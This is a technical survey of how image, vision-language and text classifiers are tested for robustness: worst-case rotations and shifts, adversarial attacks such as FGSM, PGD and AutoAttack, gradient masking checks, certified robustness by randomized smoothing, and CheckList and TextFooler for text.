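A fixed one-pixel shift tests every image in the same way. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, instead looked for the most harmful combination of rotation and shift for each image. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 24 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. Their grid contained 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, or 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 versions of every image. The results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet were:

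| Choice of rotation and shift | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged image | 76.0% |
| One random combination | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random combinations | 47.8% |
| Worst of the 775 in the grid | 31.4% |

The last figure is the robust accuracy over the grid, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy over the full range of rotations and shifts. Shifts alone lowered accuracy to 73.2% when chosen at random and to 60.4% in the worst case.

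Gradient search, which repeatedly adjusts the angle and shift in the direction that increases the network's error, did no better than choosing them at random. The error has many small peaks where the search can get stuck. Trying a grid of values is much more reliable, and it is feasible because there are only three numbers to vary.

Rotating and shifting an image also pushes parts of it out of the frame. To check whether this caused the errors, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep every pixel in view, and trained networks on the bordered images. Accuracy for the worst of ten random combinations of rotation and shift was then 29.5%, even lower than before, so the missing parts can't be the main cause of the errors.

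Adding random rotations and shifts to the training images raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2.8% to 58.9%. But on ImageNet it raised worst-case accuracy only from 31.4% to 32.9%, and lowered accuracy on unchanged images by ten points. Creating ten randomly rotated and shifted versions of each ImageNet training image, and training on the one with the largest error, raised worst-case accuracy to 52.8% without lowering accuracy on unchanged images, though training took about six times as long. Taking a majority vote over several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each test image raised worst-case accuracy further, to 56%.

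### Shifts that imitate a moving camera

When a camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the picture on one side and something new enters on the other. In a cyclic shift, the pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge, so a strip of sky can move from the top of the picture to the bottom. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated camera movement by moving a 224-pixel square crop within a 256-pixel image. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stayed in view.

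The table shows how often a one-pixel shift changed the result. "Any shift" means that at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed it.

| Model | Class changes, random shift | Class changes, any shift | Most similar image changes, any shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 34.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
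| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% |

OpenCLIP's training data included two billion captioned images, but its predicted class changed about as often as that of ResNet-50, which was trained only on ImageNet. So large datasets alone don't remove this instability. AFC, a convolutional network designed to be invariant to cyclic shifts, was the most stable of the five models under realistic shifts, but its guarantee of invariance did not hold for them.

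For the last column, Shifman and Weiss used each model's embedding to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class. This test is strict because a tiny change in the embedding can reverse the ranking of two pictures that are almost equally similar. The test matters most for programs that use the embedding directly, such as image search.

Their remedy needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every 140-pixel square within the image, and the classifier receives only the square with the highest score. After a small shift, almost all the same squares are still in the image, so the same one usually wins. If the winning square is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that it stays the same under every shift of up to Δ pixels is at least

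((n − k + 1 − 2Δ)/(n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

where n is the width of the image and k the width of the square. For one-pixel shifts, this is (83/87)², or 91%. For nine-pixel shifts, it falls to 42%. The measured stability was higher, since a classifier often gives the same answer for two different squares. DINOv2's predicted class stayed the same under every one-pixel shift for 98.8% of images, up from 93.5%, while its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

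### The Alias-Free ViT

A vision transformer, or ViT, divides an image into square patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers. It then combines these descriptions using attention, which calculates how strongly each one influences the others. A one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch, so ViTs also have a version of the sampling problem.

Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, modified a transformer called XCiT. Its attention weights come from sums over all positions, which a cyclic shift leaves unchanged. They added filters that remove fast patterns before each reduction in resolution. To deal with the problem that ReLU causes in Zhang's networks, they increase the resolution before each nonlinear step, then filter the result and reduce it again. They compared their model with the original and with a version that uses Chaman and Dokmanić's grid selection:

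| | Original XCiT-Small | Grid selection | Alias-Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82.0% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | 91.4% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Consistency, half-pixel shifts | 89.8% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| Robust accuracy, 169 whole-pixel shifts | 70.9% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Training time | 69 hours | 98 hours | 487 hours |

The shifts in the table are cyclic. Grid selection works perfectly for whole-pixel shifts but less well for half-pixel shifts, which create new values between pixels instead of moving the existing ones. The Alias-Free model handles both almost equally well.

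Michaeli and Soudry also tested crops moved by up to six pixels and realistic shifts of a fraction of a pixel. The mathematical guarantees don't cover either kind of shift, but the Alias-Free model still had higher worst-case accuracy than the other two versions of XCiT and three other transformers.

The main disadvantage is that training took seven times as long on the same eight graphics processors, mostly because of the repeated changes of resolution. The loss of accuracy was also larger on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, than on ImageNet. When the researchers trained the models from scratch on CIFAR-100, the Alias-Free version reached 83.4%, compared with 85.3% for the original.

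### Shifts and rotations in vision-language models

Vision-language models have the same weakness. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted images sideways by up to 16 pixels and compared the models' answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o changed its answer for 8% of the shifted copies, and at least one shift changed the answer for 19% of the images. The figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were 7% and 17%. The shifts were cyclic, so some of the changes may come from the seam where opposite edges of the picture meet. GPT-4o also changed 8% of its answers after rotation, after padding or cropping, and after shrinking. Because these rates are so similar, some of the changes could be ordinary variation between runs.

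In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) found flip rates of 6.2% for shifts, 7.9% for changes of size and 12.2% for rotations in Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open-weight model. Shifts changed 694 answers from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right, so the gains nearly offset the losses. Larger models were more accurate but no more stable. In the benchmark by Saxena and colleagues, enlargement and elastic distortion caused some of the largest losses.

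Some questions depend on orientation, so a model may sometimes be right to change its answer after a rotation. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) avoids this problem by asking models whether two images show the same shape despite a rotation or change of size. Models did much worse on sketches and handwritten characters than on photographs, and rotation was the hardest change. The study attributes their apparent invariance on photographs partly to familiarity with the content. Similarly, Azulay and Weiss found that networks were most stable on typical images.

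## Searching for the worst small change to an image

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make image classifiers fail by searching for a tiny change to the image. They altered photographs of unrelated objects so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and AlexNet then labeled all of them "ostrich". They called such images adversarial examples. When they added random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable, a network still classified about half of them correctly, but much smaller changes found by the search made it misclassify every digit.

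For each image x, they picked a wrong class t and looked for the smallest change r that produces it:

minimize ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = t, with every color value of x + r in its valid range

They couldn't solve this exactly for a neural network, so they used an optimization program to reduce a weighted sum of the size of the change r and a penalty for any class other than the target t. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, note that classifiers with different designs or training images often misclassify the same adversarial example. An attacker can therefore prepare images on one network and use them against another.

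### Distance limits and budgets

Most later tests fix the allowed size of the change in advance. They measure it in one of two ways:

largest change per color value: d∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

Euclidean distance: d₂ = √(Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²)

Here xᵢ is one color value of the original image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and x′ᵢ is the same value after the change. The perturbation set contains every image within a distance ε of the original, and ε is called the budget. When distance is measured as the largest change to any color value, researchers usually set ε to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Image files store colors as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by up to 8 levels.

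A limit on the change to each color value and a limit on Euclidean distance allow different changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 color values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The usual Euclidean limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets an attacker change a single value by 127 levels or every value by 2.3 levels. Neither limit allows a one-pixel shift of a photograph with sharp edges, because the shift can turn a black pixel white.

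Keeping the change to an image small does not guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people misread some attacked images even at 8/255.

### Following the gradient

Engstrom and colleagues could try a whole grid of rotations and shifts because they varied only three numbers. Even if an attacker could only raise or lower each of the 3,072 values in a small image by the maximum allowed amount, there would be 2³⁰⁷² versions to try. Most attacks therefore use the gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each value.

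The attacker first needs a number that grows as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

L(x, y) = −log p(y), with p(c) = exp(z(x, c)) / Σⱼ exp(z(x, j))

The second formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The loss is near zero when the network gives the correct class y a probability near one, and it rises as that probability falls. The gradient ∇L shows how fast the loss changes as each color value increases. The software that trains networks can compute it in one backward pass.

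The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses the gradient once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Every value with a positive gradient goes up by ε, and every value with a negative gradient goes down by ε. If the loss were a linear function of the color values, no other change within the limit would raise it more. In a real network, the gradient changes as the color values change, so the direction that raises the loss most at the original image may not do so 8 levels away.

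Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made the standard attack, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

1. Start from the original image or a random image within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every color value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
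4. Project the result, which means moving any value that has left its allowed range back to the nearest limit.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

A common setting on CIFAR-10, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* also uses, is a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255. The table follows four color values through one update, in levels from 0 to 255:

| | Value A | Value B | Value C | Value D |
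|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 120 | 64 | 200 | 3 |
| Allowed range | 112 to 128 | 56 to 72 | 192 to 208 | 0 to 11 |
| Current image | 125 | 71 | 193 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.03 | −0.7 |
| After the step | 127 | 73 | 191 | −1 |
| After the projection | 127 | 72 | 192 | 0 |

Values B and C overshoot the budget by one level, so the projection moves them back. Value D is within its budget at −1, but color values can't go below 0, so the projection raises it to 0. The size of the gradient makes no difference here, so value C moves as far as value D even though C's gradient is much smaller.

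With a Euclidean limit, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole change by a single factor. If an attack has changed two values by 0.6 and 0.8, the distance is 1, and projecting onto a limit of 0.5 halves both changes, to 0.3 and 0.4.

### AutoAttack

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and sometimes a loose one, because a better search might succeed where the attack fails. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but only 42.43% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks.

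Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack so that testers wouldn't have to tune anything. It has four parts:

| Part | Method |
|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD that adjusts its own step size |
| Targeted APGD with the DLR loss | The same search with another loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn |
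| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes |
| Square Attack | Changes random squares and keeps the changes that help, using the network's outputs but no gradients |

APGD starts with steps as large as twice the budget, so that it explores the whole perturbation set. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving the step, it continues from the best image so far.

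The second part deals with a weakness of cross-entropy. Suppose a network gives "toucan" a logit of 4.1, "pelican" 3.9 and "teapot" 0.2. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 doesn't change any prediction, but the gap between the first two grows from 0.2 to 200. The probability of "pelican" is then about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use. The computer rounds it to zero, the probability of "toucan" becomes exactly one, and the gradient of the loss is exactly zero. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this:

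DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

In the example, the ratio is −0.2/3.9, or about −0.05, both before and after the multiplication. It becomes positive when a wrong class scores highest. Croce and Hein found the same numerical problem in a published CIFAR-10 defense. Almost all the gradient entries were zero and PGD was useless until they divided the logits by a constant.

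AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports the results of each attack on a face classifier with a clean accuracy of 95.0%. Accuracy fell to 88.8% under Square Attack alone, 16.9% under FAB, 0.9% under each version of APGD, and 0% under all four together. Testing with only Square Attack would have made the network seem far more robust than it was.

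Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses.

### A network that seemed robust because of rounding

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, examined a defense by Nayebi and Ganguli that makes a network's internal units saturate, meaning that it pushes them toward their extreme values. Many units used the sigmoid function, s(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which is nearly flat for large inputs.

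Brendel and Bethge trained small three-layer networks with and without the saturation penalty and attacked them with FGSM. The table gives their accuracy:

| Network | Unmodified images | Ordinary FGSM | Stabilized FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary | 98% | 2.5% | not needed |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, ordinary | 98.7% | 0.2% | not needed |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

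The saturated networks' almost perfect robustness in the third column is misleading. In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in the ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero. Because the sign of zero is zero, FGSM returned those images unchanged, and the network was classifying the original pictures.

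Brendel and Bethge's simple fix was to compute gradients on a copy of the network with the inputs to its sigmoids scaled down. For example, if the input to a sigmoid unit is 4,000, the computer rounds the output to exactly 1 and the slope to exactly 0. Dividing the input by 1,000 changes the output only slightly, to 0.98, but raises the slope to 0.018. They built adversarial images from the copy's gradients and gave those images to the original saturated network. For the ReLU network, they scaled down the last layer instead, because the saturation occurred when logits were converted to probabilities.

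They didn't have Nayebi and Ganguli's code, so they couldn't be certain that the original networks would fail in the same way. But their own networks clearly show gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist.

### The Boundary Attack

One way around masked gradients is to do without gradients. In 2018, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class:

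1. Start from an image that the classifier already puts in another class, such as random noise or a photograph of something else.
2. Take a small random step that keeps the distance to the original image about the same.
3. Take a small step toward the original.
4. Keep the new image if the classifier still gets it wrong. Otherwise, go back and try another step.

The Boundary Attack moves a misclassified image along the boundary between the two classes so that it gradually comes to resemble the original. The attack succeeds if the final distance is within the budget. It uses only the predicted classes, so multiplying the logits by 1,000 has no effect on it, and it works on a classifier that a company offers only through a website. However, it needs many queries, because a yes-or-no answer contains much less information than a gradient with thousands of entries. Stopping the attack too early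 overestimates robustness as badly as a failed gradient attack does.

### Adapting the attack to the defense

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defenses they studied, which came from leading machine learning conferences. Almost all the designers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defense. Most of the new attacks were simpler than the designers' own, and in most cases they reduced accuracy under attack to that of an undefended network.

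Two of their standard tools deal with specific obstacles. Some defenses contain a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding every color to a multiple of 16. The attacker can run the real step when computing the prediction but pretend, when computing the gradient, that the step leaves its input unchanged. This is the backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Other defenses add randomness, so that the gradient points somewhere else each time. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, averages the gradient over n random draws r₁ to rₙ:

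∇L ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(x, y; rᵢ)

Tramèr and colleagues also found attacks that used an unsuitable loss. Even a perfect search for the highest loss can fail if raising the loss doesn't bring the image closer to being misclassified. They conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses.

A later case shows how far an automatic test can be off. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's "ensemble everything everywhere" defense gives the network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions, and combines predictions from several of its layers with a rule called CrossMax. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, built up an attack in stages and measured accuracy on 100 images from each dataset at a budget of 8/255:

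| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came when the attackers removed CrossMax during the search and then tested the resulting images on the complete defense, as Brendel and Bethge had done with the saturated network. With only 100 images, each figure is uncertain by several points, but a fall from 62% to 11% is much larger than that.

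Attackers also make mistakes. In the first version of this study, Fort found a programming error that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images, then using a separate program to check their distance from the originals and run the unmodified defense on them.

### A checklist for gradient masking

| Warning sign | Test |
|---|---|
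| Many gradient entries are exactly zero | Count them, then compute gradients on a copy with smaller logits or activations |
| One large step does as well as many small ones | Compare FGSM with PGD, and add steps until accuracy stops falling |
| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | Set ε to 255/255 |
| An attack without gradients finds more errors | Run Square Attack or the Boundary Attack |
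| Images made on another network do more harm than a direct attack | Attack a version without the defense and transfer the images |
| The gradient changes from run to run | Fix the randomness, or average over many draws |
| The loss is jagged | Plot it along the attack's direction and a random direction |
| The attack misses adversarial examples that certainly exist | Plant some and count how many it finds |

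The unlimited budget tests the attack rather than the classifier. The attacker can replace the image with any other, so a working attack should always find one that the classifier puts in a different class. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) applied this test to networks that read marked ballots. With a budget of 255/255, accuracy under one attack was still 16%, which exposed the masking.

*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports the fourth sign in two earlier defenses. An attack without gradients did more damage to each of them than AutoAttack did, so their gradients were misleading. The study's own defenses behaved as they should in the second test, where attacks with many steps did more damage than attacks with one, and accuracy leveled off as the number of steps grew.

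The planted examples come from a method by Zimmermann and colleagues. The tester replaces the network's last layer and trains the new one so that every image has a neighbor within the budget that belongs to another class. An attack that can't find these neighbors is too weak to test the real network. When Zhang and colleagues applied this method to the original evaluation of the ensemble defense, the evaluation passed only 60% of the time. Plotting the loss would also have revealed a problem, because the surface was full of spikes. The designers had instead relied on seeing that attacks on their network produced recognizable features, such as those of a cat. Such features are common in attacks on robust networks, but they can also occur in networks with very little robustness.

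*Auto-ART* (2026) automates part of the checking by testing whether an attack has reached a point where small allowed changes no longer raise the loss. It detected masking in 11 of 12 known cases, but with so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

Passing these tests makes masking less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) found that the other attacks in AutoAttack broke no images that APGD had missed. This is consistent with useful gradients, but it would also happen if all four attacks missed the same adversarial changes.

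### Randomized smoothing: a lower bound

Showing that no adversarial example exists within a given distance requires a proof. Randomized smoothing, as formulated in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), provides one by turning any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g adds random Gaussian noise to it many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common class.

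Suppose f gives the top class with probability p_A under this noise and the second most likely class with probability p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every image within the Euclidean distance

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.90 and p_B is 0.05, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64), or about 0.73. A tester who knows only p_A can assume that the classifier assigns all the other copies to a single class. This gives the simpler bound R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is 0.64 in the example. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) also describes this bound.

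The simpler bound has a geometric explanation. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and f labels 90% of them "toucan". In the worst case for the defender, all the other copies lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction the attacker moves. A boundary with 10% of the cloud beyond it is 1.28 standard deviations from the center. The attacker has to move the center that far before half the cloud is beyond the boundary and "toucan" loses its majority.

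Cohen and colleagues proved that p_A and p_B alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. A particular classifier may be robust beyond that radius, but proving it would require knowing more about f. More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it also makes the images harder to classify, which lowers p_A.

In practice, testers estimate p_A by sampling and use a cautious lower limit, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence but the radius is capped. If f gives the same class for all of 1,000 noisy copies, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 0.993. With σ at 0.5, the radius is then at most 1.23. That is too small to cover every change of 8/255 per color value on CIFAR-10, which requires a radius of 1.74. The guarantee also applies only to g, which runs f about a thousand times per image, and not to f on its own.

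The share of test images that g classifies correctly with a radius of at least ε is a lower bound on its robust accuracy, apart from the small chance of a sampling error. An attack gives an upper bound. The two bounds can be very close. For one small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a different kind of proof guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and AutoAttack shows that it is at most 32.64%. But the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

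### Where CIFAR-10 and ImageNet stand

RobustBench ranks defenses by their best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure that AutoAttack or an outside evaluation has produced. Croce and colleagues accept only networks that have mostly nonzero gradients, use no randomness and don't run an optimization for each image, with exceptions for defenses that offer proofs. These rules keep out many of the defenses that AutoAttack can't judge. The table shows the leading entries in spring 2026, with ordinary networks for comparison:

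| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255: ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, budget 4/255: ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| MIMIR with a Swin-L transformer | 78.62% | 59.68% |

All three defended networks learned from adversarial examples during training. In July 2026, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, named a different CIFAR-10 leader, MeanSparse, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. MeanSparse takes an already robust network and adds a step that suppresses small variations in its internal features. The 75.28% is its accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench also lists an attack that uses BPDA to get past the added step, and ranks MeanSparse second:

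| Network that MeanSparse modifies | Before | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, an earlier leader | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, first on that list | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the apparent gain disappears, and the modified network does slightly worse than the original. The attack may not have been equally strong on both networks, but no evidence remains that the added step helps. MeanSparse is ranked second on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list for the same reason.

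No later model has overtaken these. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' network as first on CIFAR-10 in June 2026, and Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. RobustBench is incomplete, however. Its ImageNet table omits a result from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images.

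A high rank also doesn't guarantee robustness to every other perturbation. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three networks trained to resist changes of 8/255 classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Such training does help on average across all the corruptions in that benchmark.

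## Testing text classifiers with typos, synonyms and paraphrases

The strongest attacks on images change every color value by a few levels in the direction given by the gradient. Text has no such small steps. A program can replace "good" with "great" or "goof", but a reader can see either replacement. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) points out that changing a single word can also drastically alter a paragraph's meaning. The few invisible changes are technical tricks, such as the zero-width spaces in Tran's collection of text perturbations.

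A change that looks small to a reader may greatly alter a language model's input. Most language models use a program called a tokenizer to split text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and a typo can turn one familiar token into several rare ones. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) compared a tokenizer-based model with one that builds each word from its characters. When the prompts were in capital letters, the tokenizer-based model lost three times as much accuracy as the character-based one.

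### Random and searched changes

Rawal and Toneva (2023), in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, divide the design of a text perturbation into four choices:

1. The transformation, such as replacing a word with a synonym.
2. The constraints, such as leaving very short words alone.
3. The goal, which is a number that the program tries to make as large or as small as possible.
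4. The search method, which decides the changes to try and their order.

A random test needs only the first two. An attack also needs a goal, usually to lower the probability of the correct class, and a search method that works without small steps. Both kinds of test exist at every level of a text:

| Level | Random change | Searched change |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Swap two neighboring letters in a random word | Try misspellings until the prediction changes |
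| Word | Replace one place name with another | Replace the most influential words with the most damaging synonyms |
| Sentence | Paraphrase the text or add an irrelevant sentence | Add whichever of several sentences causes the worst answer |

Changes to words need more checking than changes to letters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) generated typos automatically, since people can usually understand a text with a few of them. Three annotators checked riskier changes by hand, such as deleting words or replacing them with synonyms.

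### CheckList's three kinds of test

CheckList, the testing tool by Ribeiro and colleagues, organizes tests in a grid. Each row is a capability that the task requires, such as knowing the relevant vocabulary, handling negation, coping with typos or understanding the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

| Test type | What the tester does | What counts as a failure in sentiment analysis |
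|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple sentences with known labels | A wrong label |
| Invariance | Makes a label-preserving change | The predicted class changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1 |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change with a known effect, such as adding an insult to a complaint | The sentiment score moves in the wrong direction by more than 0.1 |

Templates produce many sentences at once. With three negations, four verbs and five nouns, "I {negation} {verb} the {noun}" gives 60 sentences. CheckList also uses a language model to suggest words for a gap. For "I really ___ the flight", the model's suggestions include "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret". The tester then sorts the suggestions into positive, negative and neutral.

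### A small test suite for hotel reviews

Suppose a hotel chain has a classifier that estimates the probability that a review is positive, and labels the review positive if this is at least 0.5. A tester changes names, places and spelling:

| Original | Change | Probability before | Probability after | Class changes? | CheckList result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria at reception helped us | Maria → Aisha | 0.91 | 0.88 | No | Pass |
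| Our stay in Oslo was fine | Oslo → Lagos | 0.58 | 0.41 | Yes | Fail |
| I would stay here again | again → agian | 0.53 | 0.48 | Yes | Pass |
| The breakfast was excellent | excellent → excellnet | 0.97 | 0.62 | No | Pass |

The third review passes because its probability moved by only 0.05. CheckList's rule doesn't count such near-ties as failures, so its failure rate is never higher than the flip rate. The fourth review also passes, although the typo greatly reduced the classifier's confidence.

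The tester then runs the whole suite:

| Test | Reviews | Class changes | Failures | Flip rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 200 | 6 | 4 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Places | 100 | 12 | 9 | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| Typos | 500 | 45 | 30 | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| All | 800 | 63 | 43 | 7.9% | 5.4% |

The combined rate of 5.4% depends mostly on how many typo tests the suite contains. The separate rates are more useful, and here they suggest that place names are the main problem. But with only 100 reviews, the standard error of that 9% is almost three percentage points. The tester should also read the failed cases, in case a typo has changed the meaning of a review.

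A tester who tries five cities per review must decide how to combine the results. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark known as HELM, takes a model's worst result over a set of harmless changes to each input. It applies this measure only to classification, question answering and information retrieval, because it is hard to specify how a change should affect the correct output when a model writes long texts. HELM leaves out attacks that search for damaging changes, since they would need too many queries. Its worst case therefore covers only a few fixed changes and is much milder than the worst case an attacker could find.

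### What CheckList found

Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained on film reviews. They used tweets to airlines for the invariance and directional tests, and templates for the functionality tests. These are some of the failure rates, in percent:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
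|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance: swap two neighboring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Invariance: change a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Invariance: change a place | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Invariance: add a random link or username | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Functionality: "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
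| Functionality: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

Ribeiro and colleagues chose tests with high failure rates for publication, so averaging the columns would make the models look worse than they were. The individual failures are still informative. BERT correctly labeled 91.5% of the film review sentences that contained a negation, yet it failed 84.8% of the tests in the last row. Besides the negation, the template contains few of the clues to the writer's opinion that real reviews often have.

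CheckList also helped the team behind Microsoft's service, who already knew their model well. In about five hours, they came up with roughly 30 tests and discovered many unknown bugs, although customers had long been using the service. In a separate experiment, 18 participants had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without CheckList found an average of 2.2 significant bugs, those given its list of capabilities found 5.5, and those also given the templates found 6.2.

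### TextFooler

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, searches for the most damaging synonyms. It needs only the classifier's predictions and probabilities, and works in four steps:

1. Rank the words. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and measures how much the probability of the correct class falls. If the deletion changes the prediction, it adds the rise in the probability of the new class. It skips function words such as "the".
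2. Propose synonyms. For the most important word, it takes up to 50 words with similar embeddings.
3. Filter them. It keeps those with the same part of speech, and only if the whole sentence stays similar enough by an automatic measure.
4. Query the classifier with each remaining candidate. If any of them changes the prediction, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stops. Otherwise, it makes the replacement that lowers the correct class's probability most and moves on to the next word.

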